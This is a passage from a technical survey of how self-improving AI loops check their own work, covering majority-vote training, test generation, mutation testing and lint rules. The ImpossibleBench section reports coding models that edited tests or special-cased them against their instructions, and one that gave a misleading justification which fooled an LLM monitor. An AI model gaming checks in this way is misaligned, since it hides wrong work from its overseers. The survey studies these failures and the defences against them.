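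An extreme version has no tests and treats the model's most common answer as the right one. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and rewarded those that agreed with the most common answer. Early in training, accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as it did when rewards were based on true answers. On the hardest of three training sets, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

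Giving the same answer every time is optimal under this reward, because the model's answers then always match. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science questions that calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it earned the full reward.

Wrong majority answers don't always do this much damage. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared the weight changes that majority answers and true answers would produce from the same responses. The expected changes pointed in the same direction in all five models, within measurement error. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but a first-order estimate showed that training on the whole batch would still have improved the model on 82% of those problems. Each weight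 change combines many problems, and the errors on different problems mostly cancelled out.

As the number of problems in a batch grows, the part of the weight change that points in a wrong direction, relative to the size of the correct change, approaches:

misdirection = ε × (s_e/s_g) × √(ρ_e/ρ_g)

ε is the share of problems with a wrong majority answer. s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the error and of the correct signal on one problem. ρ_e measures how far the errors on different problems point in the same direction, and ρ_g does the same for the correct signals. If the errors are unrelated, ρ_e is zero and the misdirection disappears in a large enough batch. If ε is 0.3 and the errors match the correct signals in both size and alignment, the misdirection stays at 0.3 however large the batch is.

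Similarly, Wilson and colleagues found that randomly reversing 30% of correct rewards left the direction intact, while reversing the same share by a rule common to all problems destroyed it. This refines the earlier distinction between random and repeated errors. An error that recurs every time a problem comes up can still do little harm if errors on other problems push the model in different directions. Answering 0 to everything is an error shared by all problems, which probably explains how promising early training can end in collapse. Even without a collapse, the model that Wilson and colleagues trained on true answers finished ahead.

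Several changes make self-agreement safer. Training was much more stable and about as effective when Shafayat and colleagues used fixed majority answers taken from the model before training. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version. Accuracy stayed stable, while ordinary majority voting led to sharp declines in all three models tested. But a model can misunderstand both versions of a question in the same way, so consensus provides "no independent guarantee of correctness" (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026).

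### Checks that can only be added

One way to limit gaming is to let a loop add checks but never delete or change existing ones, and to require every accepted program to pass them all. Adding a check then can't cause a rejected program to be accepted, as long as the new check doesn't affect how the old ones run.

The table shows four leap-year functions that all pass the original tests for 1996, 2000, 2023 and 2024. The loop then adds a correct test that 1900 is not a leap year, and later a wrong test that 2100 is a leap year.

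| Function | Original tests | After adding 1900 | After also adding 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | accept | accept | reject |
| Ignores the century rule | accept | reject | reject |
| Accepts century years only if divisible by 1000 | accept | accept | reject |
| Ignores the century rule except in 1900 | accept | accept | accept |

The number of wrong functions that pass falls from three to two and then to one. But after the wrong test is added, the only function that still passes is a wrong one with a special case for 1900. The additions let no new wrong function pass, but they rejected the correct one, so the share of passing functions that are wrong rose from 75% to 100%.

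The rule also doesn't ensure that a new test is useful. A test for 2028 would be correct, but all four functions pass it. If the loop accepts only programs that pass every test, such tests only waste time. They are more dangerous if the loop scores programs by the share of tests passed. A program that fails one of five tests scores 80%, but after 95 trivial tests are added, it scores 99%.

Designers may want to remove a test because a requirement has changed, the test is wrong, or the suite has become too slow. Code-A1 keeps a store of tests that earlier programs failed, and removes each test once the current programs pass it. This keeps the store focused on unsolved problems, but an old bug could return unnoticed until the test writer finds it again.

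### What coding models do when a test is wrong

An honest proposer can't get past the wrong test for 2100, but one that writes special cases can. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what coding models do in this position in *ImpossibleBench*. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and altered the tests so that no correct program could pass. They changed a single expected answer in one version of each task and added a test that contradicted an existing one in the other.

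The models could read and edit the tests. Their instructions were to follow the written task description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and report any wrong test, so a pass meant that the model had violated its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with a contradiction, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with a changed answer.

Some models edited the tests, while others wrote programs that recognised the tested case and returned the required result. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods. *EvilGenie* (2025) found similar behaviour without planting a wrong test. One of its problems contained an incorrect test by mistake, and GPT-5 added special logic to pass it instead of writing a correct program.

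These rates don't show how often the models would cheat on tasks they could solve honestly. All the models date from 2025, and some passes may come from misunderstanding the task. But the results are relevant to a verifier that extends itself, because any loop that adds tests automatically will sometimes add a wrong one.

Zhong and colleagues also tested several defences. The table gives cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests.

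| Defence | Model | Tasks | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3 | SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | average of all models | SWE-bench | 38% | 33% |

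Stricter instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the short problems but helped much less on the larger ones. Letting models stop and ask for a human reduced cheating substantially in the two OpenAI models but much less in Claude Opus 4.1.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, because a model can't write a special case for a test it hasn't seen. However, the models also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks, presumably because they could no longer use the tests to find their own mistakes. Making the tests read-only avoided most of this drop. It worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Read-only access prevents tampering, but a model can still exploit gaps in the tests by writing special cases.

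A loop can also use another LLM to look for cheating. In the same study, LLM monitors caught 86–89% of cheating attempts on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, a model kept the wrong behaviour that a test required and said this was for compatibility with older code, and the monitor accepted that explanation.

Such a monitor is also a verifier, and the proposer may learn to get past it. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, but METR points out that if future models appear to cheat much less, they may have become more honest or they may have learned to avoid detection.

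### Who checks the new check?

Suppose a loop proposes the wrong test for 2100. A second verifier could check the test, but that verifier can also make mistakes, and checking it would require a third. To end this regress, the designers have to trust something the loop can't change.

People are the most common final check. Chen and colleagues found that in nearly all the work they surveyed, an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the results. A person can look up whether 2100 is a leap year, but may not have time to review thousands of new tests, and may not notice that a suite testing only 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025 contains no leap years.

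A written specification can also show whether a test is wrong. The rule for century years, for example, shows that the test for 2100 is wrong, but someone or something still has to compare the test with the rule. The models in *ImpossibleBench* had a description of each task but often followed the tests instead. The specification may also be incomplete or wrong.

The loop can automate the comparison by running the new test on a separately written program that people already trust, as Wang and colleagues did in Code-A1. Zhong and colleagues used the same idea to check the altered SWE-bench tests that an LLM had written for them. They ran the tests on the original correct fix and on the unfixed code, both of which should have failed. At least one of the two passed in 8.8% of the tasks with a changed answer and 3.4% of those with a contradiction, and the researchers removed these tasks. The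 main drawback is that somebody must already have solved the problem.

A loop without a trusted program can check new tests against the programs it is judging. *ACE* (2026) generates test inputs without expected answers and discards any input on which every candidate program fails, because such inputs are usually invalid. This rule is reasonable for finding crashes, but if a loop applied it to tests with expected answers, it would discard the correct leap-year test for 1900 whenever every candidate ignored the century rule.

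*CoSPlay* (2026) uses generated programs and generated tests to check each other, and derives how good each group must be for this to work. The tests have to meet a stricter standard than the programs. But the inputs that best separate right programs from wrong ones are also the hardest for the model to answer correctly.

The remaining option is an anchor, a fixed set of cases with trusted answers. It can be small, because it only has to show when the verifier's score and true quality begin to diverge. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of their hardest training set, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. At that point, the model's accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its peak. But if a loop uses the same 170 problems to select models for long enough, it can overfit to them, as with any fixed benchmark.

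## Adding tests automatically

A loop can extend its own test suite if it has an anchor or some other trusted way to judge new tests. In the earlier worked example, an LLM makes 100 proposals, of which 20 are correct, and the verifier passes those 20 along with 8 of the 80 wrong ones. The table shows how adding tests of different quality could change the accepted work.

| Test suite | Correct proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Correct share of accepted work |
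|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| With new tests that repeat the old blind spots | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| With new tests that catch most of the remaining mistakes | 20 | 1.6 | 93% |
| With the same tests, if they also reject 30% of correct work | 14 | 1.6 | 90% |

In the third row, the share of wrong proposals that pass falls from 10% to 2%. For a given LLM, the share of accepted proposals that are correct depends only on how often correct proposals pass compared with wrong ones, so the new tests could reject 80% of the correct work before the accepted work became as unreliable as it was at the start. In the last row, the loop accepts about 16 proposals instead of 28 because the tests also reject correct work. The harm is greater if they always reject the same kind of correct work, because the loop can then never improve in that area.

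The second row shows that even a thousand correct tests add nothing if the mistakes that passed the old tests also pass the new ones, so the number of tests added is a poor measure of improvement.

### Where the right answers come from

New test inputs are easy to generate, but new oracles, which supply the correct answers, are harder to get. A two-line program can list every year from 1 to 10,000, but something else has to determine whether each one is a leap year. If the answers come from the function that ignores the century rule, 75 of the 10,000 tests will be wrong, and those 75 are the only tests that could have exposed the function's mistake.

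| Source of the right answer | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and memory faults | programs that fail outright | wrong answers from a program that runs normally |
| The current program | unwanted changes in behaviour | bugs the program already has |
| A reference solution | differences from that solution | mistakes in the solution itself |
| A specification or general property | violations of the stated rule | anything the rule leaves out |
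| Agreement among several programs | mistakes that only some of them make | mistakes they share |
| A person | mistakes in the requirement as well as in the program | whatever the person overlooks |

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls crashes and similar failures the implicit oracle, because they are errors whatever the program is for. It contrasts this with the general oracle, the program's true expected behaviour, which is often vague and may not be written down. A faulty leap-year function can return wrong answers without crashing, so the implicit oracle would miss the fault.

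Many test generators run the current program on a new input and record its output as the expected answer. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a calculator that should add two numbers but subtracts when the first is 10. The generator's test for 5 and 5 correctly expects 10, but its test for 10 and 8 expects 2 instead of 18.

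Tests of this kind are good at catching regressions, changes that break something that used to work. But they also help preserve existing bugs, since a corrected calculator will fail the second test. In a self-improvement loop, this danger grows with each round. Once the verifier has wrongly accepted a program, that program can become the oracle for the next batch of tests, which makes the mistake much harder to remove.

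A reference solution can expose old bugs too, but it may include details that the task didn't require, such as the exact wording of an error message. A test that checks for those details will reject other correct programs.

A test can check a general property without a solution or a list of answers. For example, any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years, so a test can count how many a function reports. The function that ignores the century rule reports 100 and fails. But the test can miss a bug if it checks only some inputs. A function that accepts century years only when they are divisible by 1000 passes for the years 1601 to 2000, where it reports 97, and fails for 2001 to 2400, where it reports 96.

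Comparing the outputs of several programs takes even less work, but it only helps if the programs make different mistakes, and models often make the same ones. A person can notice that the requirement itself is wrong, which none of the automatic sources can do. But human review takes the most work, so the practical problem is finding the few inputs worth reviewing.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

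When a complete specification exists, a loop can generate exactly the tests it needs. Counterexample-guided synthesis, a technique older than LLMs, works like this:

1. A synthesizer writes a program that passes all the tests collected so far.
2. A checker compares the program with the specification and looks for an input on which they disagree.
3. If the checker finds one, that input and the answer required by the specification become a new test.
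4. The synthesizer tries again, and the process ends when no disagreement exists.

Suppose the specification is the full leap-year rule, and the first two tests are for 1996 and 2023.

| Round | Program's rule for leap years | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | divisible by 4 | 1900 |
| 2 | divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 2000 |
| 3 | as in round 2, plus years divisible by 1000 | 1600 |
| 4 | divisible by 4, but century years only if divisible by 400 | none |

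Three added tests were enough because each one ruled out the program the synthesizer had just written. Years picked at random would rarely do this. The tests also accumulate, so the synthesizer can't repeat an earlier mistake.

The specification limits this process. If it omits the 400-year exception, the checker will accept the program from round 2, and the process will stop there. The new tests spell out what the specification already implies, so they can raise the limit from that of a small test suite to that of the specification, but no further.

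The second step is also much harder for ordinary software. A checker for leap years can try 400 consecutive years, and a few thousand more to be safe, but nobody has a complete specification for a web framework, and no checker could search every input. LLM-based loops therefore usually replace the checker with more tests, which can miss a disagreement.

### Mutation testing

Without a complete specification, how can a loop tell whether a suite has gaps? A common measure is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Coverage shows that a line ran, not that any test would have failed if the line had been wrong. Mutation testing measures this more directly. It plants a small fault in the program, runs the suite, and records whether any test fails. Each faulty copy is a mutant, and a test that fails on it "kills" it. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM-RF*,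 give the usual formula:

mutation score = killed mutants / all mutants × 100%

The table applies this to a correct leap-year function and its original tests for 1996, 2000, 2023 and 2024.

| Planted fault | Do the four tests catch it? | A test that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the century rule | no | 1900 |
| Accept century years if divisible by 1000, not 400 | no | 1600 |
| Check divisibility by 2 instead of 4 | no | 2022 |
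| Treat every century year as ordinary | yes | 2000 |
| Always answer "leap" | yes | 2023 |

The function fits on one line, so a single test gives it 100% line coverage, but the four tests have a mutation score of only 40%. The third mutant exposes a gap unrelated to centuries, since the suite contains no even year that isn't a leap year. Adding tests for 1900, 1600 and 2022 raises the score to 100%.

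No test can kill an equivalent mutant, whose code differs from the original but behaves the same. For example, if a function has already checked that a year is divisible by 4, changing its next check from divisibility by 100 to divisibility by 25 won't change its answers. By Rice's theorem, no program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so a score below 100% doesn't prove that the suite has a gap.

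Mutation testing can select test inputs, but it doesn't supply the correct outputs. Suppose the current leap-year function ignores the century rule. If a mutant adds the rule, the generator will treat the correction as a fault and kill the mutant with a test that requires 1900 to be a leap year. This test raises the mutation score but makes the bug harder to fix, because a correct version of the function will fail it.

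The approach is now used at industrial scale. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) describes ACH, a system that writes tests to catch a particular kind of fault, in this case privacy violations. An LLM reads a description of an earlier bug and adds a similar one to a piece of code, producing a "mutant". If the existing tests still pass, a second LLM call judges whether the mutant behaves the same as the original code. If it doesn't, a third call writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

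ACH processed 10,795 classes in the code of Meta's Android apps. It produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed, and its equivalence check classified 4,660 of them as real changes in behaviour. These led to 571 new tests, only about one for every eight mutants. Almost half of the tests (277) added no line coverage, so a tool that aimed only at coverage would have discarded them.

Equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original code, waste computation in this process but don't lead to useless tests. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* points out that ACH ends with a test that kills the mutant, which proves that the mutant behaves differently from the original.

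In two trials, engineers from Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. The acceptance rate is good evidence that the tests were worth having, since the engineers were deciding what to add to their own code, but it doesn't show how many real bugs the tests prevented. Each test had to pass on the current code, so ACH couldn't find a privacy bug that was already there unless an engineer noticed something odd in a proposed test.

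Running thousands of mutants is slow, so Bruches and colleagues trained a model to predict, from only the code and a proposed test, whether the test will run, add coverage and raise the mutation score. Its average F1 score was 0.69, where 1 is perfect. This may be enough to discard unpromising tests early. Using the model for the final decision would be worse than running the tests, because a test writer could learn to exploit the model's errors.

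### Wrong programs that new tests expose

Several projects have added tests to a benchmark and counted how many previously accepted programs then failed. EvalPlus (2023) did this for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. It generated many more inputs for each exercise and ran a reference solution on them to get the expected outputs. Many LLM-written programs that had passed the original tests turned out to be wrong. Zhang's comparison, described earlier, used EvalPlus's larger test suites.

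Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, applied the same idea to whole software projects in SWE-bench. For each task, GPT-4o read the problem description, the existing tests and the relevant code, and wrote additional tests. The researchers ran these on the reference fix and on coding agents' fixes that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand, since a fix can differ from the reference and still be right.

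One task concerned a function that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values, some of which were missing. The original test covered only data with missing values in both *x* and *y*. An agent's fix removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The fix passed the original test but failed a new test in which only *x* had a missing value.

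On SWE-bench Verified, the new tests exposed 92 wrong fixes across 26 tasks. Agents had submitted 584 fixes for these tasks that passed the original tests, so about 16% were false accepts. The detected rate for the whole benchmark must have been much lower, since these tasks make up only 5% of it. The automated attacker mentioned earlier got wrong solutions past the original tests on a much larger share of tasks, presumably because it was searching for gaps, as a self-improvement loop might eventually do.

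Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a problem that was easier to correct than missing tests. SWE-bench uses a program to read the test log and work out which tests passed, and this program misread some entries, such as those that ran over two lines. Correcting it exposed 79 wrong fixes on SWE-bench Verified, nearly as many as the new tests did. Adding tests alone would therefore have missed almost half of the false accepts.

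Together, the corrections changed 11 positions in the SWE-bench Verified ranking and left the first- and second-place agents tied. In a loop that picks the next parent by score, errors of this size could promote the wrong agent. But Yu, Zhu and colleagues tested finished fixes, and neither they nor EvalPlus ran a loop with stronger tests to see whether its agents improved.

### Tests that reject correct work

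SWE-bench tests can also reject correct fixes. The tests come from real projects, and some check details that the task description never mentions. To produce SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 professional developers screen the tasks for unclear descriptions and for tests that would reject a correct fix. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 remaining tasks and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 still had flawed tests that could reject correct work.

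The audit concentrated on tasks that models often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, had such tests. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, were broken.

Adding tests can't repair a suite that is too strict. Someone has to change or remove the faulty test, which reopens the opportunities for gaming described earlier. A suite can also be both too strict and too lenient, as SWE-bench Verified was. A loop that adds tests to such a suite would raise the standard on some tasks but make no progress on others.

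An experiment at Meta shows that automatic test writers can make the problem worse. Becker and colleagues deliberately generated tests that passed on the existing code and failed on an engineer's proposed change, which meant that the change had altered the program's behaviour. Most changes are supposed to alter behaviour, so it was difficult to tell accidental alterations from intended ones.

Their more successful method starts from the purpose of the change:

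1. An LLM reads the change, its title and its summary, and infers what the engineer wanted to do.
2. It lists mistakes that someone could make while doing this.
3. It plants each mistake in the old version of the program, producing a set of mutants.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on a mutant.
5. The system runs these tests on the engineer's actual change and keeps the ones that fail.

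This method produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of the proposed changes. A simpler method, which treated the change itself as the mutant, did so for 4.0%. Tests written without knowledge of the change did even worse. Automatic filters then removed many likely false alarms, which cut the number of cases people had to review by about 70%.

The researchers took 41 of the surviving cases to the engineers and asked whether the change in behaviour was intended. Eight were confirmed bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. That result is useful to people, who can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but a loop that automatically refused every change with a failing test would have blocked up to 33 good changes to stop 8 bad ones. With so few cases, the true share of bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%.

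The design is still promising for self-improving systems. The software finds an input on which the old and new versions give different outputs, and a person only has to say which output is right. This takes less human effort than checking a whole test suite.

### Do better tests lead to better programs?

A test that exposes a wrong program helps anyone choosing between finished programs. Adding such tests to a loop may not lead to better programs, because the proposer may produce new kinds of errors that the tests miss. The oldest evidence on this comes from automated program repair, which ran generate-and-test loops long before LLMs could write code.

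GenProg, one of the best-known repair tools, starts with a buggy program and a test suite that contains at least one failing test. It creates random patches by deleting code or inserting code copied from elsewhere in the program. Patches that pass more tests are more likely to be kept for the next round, where the tool combines and alters them. It stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

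Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, tested GenProg and a similar tool on buggy programs from an introductory programming course. Each of the six assignments had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and a tool generated most of the other from the instructor's solution. The researchers used one suite to repair the programs and the other to evaluate the repairs.

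GenProg's patches had to pass all of the instructor's tests, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. If a program already passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were at least as likely to break behaviour covered by the held-out tests as to improve it. This is worrying for a self-improvement loop because its programs pass most of their tests in the later rounds. The students, who were novice programmers, did no better. Their own fixes also overfitted, even though they could see only how many tests they had passed.

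Better test suites led to better programs. When Smith and colleagues gave the tools only a quarter, half or three quarters of the instructor's tests, the patches passed fewer held-out tests. The trend was clear but weak, and many patches went against it.

The source of the tests mattered more. Patches guided by the instructor's tests did much better on held-out tests than patches guided by the generated ones. The two suites were similar in size, with 42 and 53 tests. Wrong expected outputs can't explain the gap, because the generated tests took theirs from a correct solution. One possible reason is that the generator picked inputs to cover every branch of that solution, while the instructor picked them to cover the different cases in the requirements. A buggy student program may fail on a case for which the correct solution has no separate branch. But each group of patches was measured on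 the other suite, so part of the gap could be due to the instructor's tests being harder to pass.

### Regressions and incomplete fixes

Smith and colleagues had a correct solution to generate tests from. Yu, Martinez and colleagues studied the more usual case, where the only oracle is the buggy program itself. They distinguished two ways a patch can overfit. It may break behavior that used to be correct (a regression), or it may fix the bug for only some of the affected inputs (an incomplete fix).

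They used a repair tool called Nopol, which corrects faulty conditions in Java programs, and tried to keep out the generated tests that recorded the bug:

1. Nopol finds a patch that passes the original, human-written tests.
2. A test generator runs the unrepaired program and records its outputs as the expected answers.
3. The method adds one generated test to the suite and runs Nopol again.
4. If Nopol finds a patch that passes everything, the new test stays. If not, the test probably contradicts the human-written ones, so the method discards it.
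5. After trying every generated test, the method returns the latest patch.

Tests generated from the unrepaired program should help prevent regressions. The program handles most inputs correctly, so most of the tests are correct and can catch patches that break what already works. But for inputs that the bug affects, every generated test has the wrong answer. The method can discard such a test but cannot correct its answer.

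Nopol found patches for 42 of 224 real bugs. Of these patches, 19 introduced regressions and 13 were detectably incomplete; 6 had both problems.

| Problem with the original patch | Patches affected | Improved by generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 19 | 16 |
| Incomplete fix | 13 | 2 |

In six cases the regressions disappeared completely. Among the incomplete fixes, two others got worse, so there was no overall gain. The number of fully correct patches rose from two to three, although the researchers checked only one new patch per bug by hand. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017), an earlier version of the work, concluded that generated tests change the patches but rarely make a wrong one correct.

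The generated tests also missed many wrong patches. To measure overfitting, Yu, Martinez and colleagues corrected the tests' wrong expected outputs by running the properly repaired program. Even with these corrections, the tests found problems in only 26 of the 40 wrong patches. The other 14, more than a third, passed because no test had an input that exposed the error. A person had to read the code to see that they were wrong.

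These tools are far weaker than current LLMs, which can read a description of the bug and infer what the program should do. An LLM can therefore sometimes write a correct test for an input that the program gets wrong. But a modern loop that takes its oracles from its current program will hit the same limit, because the limit comes from the oracle, not the quality of the repair tool.

### Training on generated tests

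In the more recent Code-A1 project, Wang and colleagues trained a test writer together with a coder. They also used generated tests as a fixed suite for ordinary reinforcement learning. To compare sources of tests, they trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coder several times, changing only where the tests came from, and measured each trained coder on three benchmarks.

| Source of the training tests | Coder's average score |
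|---|---|
| No training | 51.2% |
| Untrained test writer | 55.4% |
| People | 56.2% |
| Trained test writer | 56.8% |

Here the loop's final measured quality was only half a point higher with generated tests than with human-written ones. Wang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain. Tests from an untrained model already brought most of the improvement, which may be the more striking result. The trained test writer was trained using a known correct program for every exercise, so this isn't evidence that a loop can work without trusted answers.

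Zhang's comparison of small and large test suites, described earlier, found an even smaller effect. Better tests made little difference to these models, while weak tests let through many bad GenProg patches, probably because the two kinds of loop use tests differently. GenProg stops as soon as a patch passes, so a bug the suite misses can end up in the finished program. Reinforcement learning averages over many exercises, and these small models were probably still far below the limit set by even the weaker suites.

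None of these experiments ran an LLM under one test suite until it stopped improving and then switched to a stronger suite. That would be the most direct test of whether generated tests can raise the limit.

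## Turning past mistakes into lint rules

A lint rule needs only a pattern that is always wrong, whereas a new test needs a trusted source for the right answer. Past mistakes are a good source of such patterns. Once a reviewer has rejected a piece of code, a lint rule can reject the same pattern everywhere else, including in code that no test runs.

### From a review comment to a blocking check

In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026) describe a typical mistake from their work at Microsoft. A coding agent pasted values straight into log messages, producing text like "User 42 signed in". The reviewer wanted a message template, which stores the sentence and the number separately so engineers can search for every entry about user 42.

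Their team turned the comment into a written instruction for the agent. Turning it into a lint rule would take four steps:

1. Generalise the comment. "Don't paste the user number into this message" would prevent only one mistake, and "keep the logs searchable" is too vague for a program to check. "Never paste values into the message of a log call" is about right.
2. Write a pattern that matches violations.
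3. Test the pattern on bad code, which it should flag, and on good code, which it should leave alone.
4. Run the rule on every proposed change and refuse any change that breaks it.

The table compares two versions of this rule on C# code, where a `$` before a string means that values are inserted into it. The text search flags any line containing both `log.` and `$"`. The parsing rule parses the code and flags a log call only if its message is a `$` string.

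| Code | Should the rule flag it? | Text search | Parsing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `log.Info($"User {id} signed in");` | yes | flags | flags |
| `log.Info("User {Id} signed in", id);` | no | passes | passes |
| `// Never write log.Info($"...")` | no | flags | passes |
| `var m = $"User {id} signed in";` and, on the next line, `log.Info(m);` | yes | passes | passes |

The third example is a comment that warns against the mistake, so the text search is wrong to flag it (a false reject). Both versions miss the last example (a false accept) because the program stores the message in a variable first. To catch it, a rule would have to follow the value from one line to the next, which some analysers can do.

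Both kinds of error occur in practice. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a guard that blocked dangerous commands for the version-control program Git. The guard also blocked a harmless documentation edit because the edit quoted one of those commands, and it missed a dangerous command when an extra option came before the forbidden words.

### What lint rules can express

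Many software projects now contain an instruction file for coding agents, often named AGENTS.md. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) groups the instructions in these files by how a program could enforce them. The examples in the table come from the instruction file for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor.

| Kind of instruction | Example | How ContextCov enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Process | never compile with `npm run compile` | intercepts the command before it runs |
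| Source code | no brackets around a function's only parameter when they aren't needed | searches the structure of the code |
| Architecture | new files in the `workbench` folder must go in one of four subfolders | checks file paths and which files import which |
| Design principle | a component must not change another one through its stored settings | asks an LLM, which can only warn |

The source-code rule is an ordinary lint rule, and the architecture rule applies the same idea to a whole project. To check the design principle, a program would have to determine which component a setting belongs to and why the code is changing it. ContextCov uses an LLM for that judgment and doesn't let the LLM block anything, since it may be wrong.

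Lint rules mostly can't check whether a feature does the right thing. No pattern in the text separates a correct leap-year function from every incorrect one. A lint rule could prevent the century mistake throughout a project by forbidding programmers from writing their own leap-year calculation and requiring Python's built-in `calendar.isleap`, but only because somebody has already written a correct function. For a new feature, a lint rule can require a test, but the test still needs an oracle for the feature's behaviour.

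### Instructions to read and checks that block

An agent can overlook a written instruction, especially in a long session or when the surrounding code does the opposite. An executable check passes or fails the code whether or not the agent has read the rule.

Sharma compared the two approaches on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. ContextCov used LLMs to turn each project's written instructions into checks, and gave the agent the error messages from those checks. Every method was limited to five rounds of feedback. Agents complied with 67.0% of the constraints when they only had the written instructions, and with 88.3% when they also had the checks. With feedback from an LLM's own reflection, they complied with only 50.3%. Sharma reports that the checks didn't make the agents worse at solving the tasks.

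Evidence on whether written instructions help agents is mixed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites one study in which instruction files did not consistently help agents solve tasks and raised costs by more than 20%. In another, randomly chosen rules worked about as well as rules selected by people.

Written rules can still help a model that reviews code, such as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, recommends them for judgments that are hard to write as a program, and leaves mechanical checks to linters. In one example, a programmer renames a notification that the software sends, to tidy the code. The program still compiles, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. A short written rule describes this dependency for the reviewing model.

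In OpenAI's own evaluation, the reviewing model found 98% of the required problems with such rules and 58.3% without them. Srikanth gives no figure for false alarms, but says that broad instructions easily produced unhelpful comments. He advises trying each rule on a violation, a similar but safe change, and an unrelated change, much like testing a lint rule. A model that reads rules is still a learned grader, however, and Srikanth says that tests and required approvals should remain the checks that block changes.

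*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that used both kinds of rule. In five months, the team built an internal product of about a million lines with Codex, without writing any code by hand. Codex also wrote the project's custom linters, which check file sizes, naming and dependencies between parts of the program. Their error messages include repair instructions, which the agent sees as soon as it breaks a rule. The team often records review comments as documentation first, then turns them into code if documentation isn't enough.

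The team first tried a single long instruction file, which became "a graveyard of stale rules". The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents. They also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they gave that job to agents that regularly look for violations.

This is a practitioner's account with no comparison group, and OpenAI sells the agent. Böckeler (2026) points out this commercial interest in *Harness Engineering*. She also notes that the measures all concern the code's internal quality and maintainability, and she finds no description of how the team verified that the product behaves correctly.

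### Can LLMs write the rules?

Codex wrote its linters at the request of engineers who knew what they wanted to forbid. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) automated more of the process by starting from old bug fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

One of these fixes involved `devm_kzalloc`, a function that reserves memory. If it fails, it returns a null pointer, and a program can crash if it uses that pointer without checking it first. Developers had fixed this mistake at least six times since 2017, but no tool checked for it. The function's name appears more than 7,000 times in the kernel, so having an LLM read every use would be expensive.

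KNighter has an LLM write a checker once, and an ordinary analyser then runs it on the whole kernel:

1. The LLM reads the fix and describes the general mistake.
2. It plans and writes a checker, and repairs any compilation errors.
3. The system runs the checker on the affected files before and after the fix. The checker is valid if it gives fewer warnings after the fix than before, and fewer than 50 after the fix.
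4. The system runs each valid checker on the whole kernel, and an LLM examines a sample of the warnings.
5. If there are too many false alarms, another LLM call revises the checker, which must still pass the third step.

The first `devm_kzalloc` checker gave a false alarm because it didn't recognise one common way of checking for a null pointer. The revised checker recognised it, and the search for missing null checks uncovered three new bugs.

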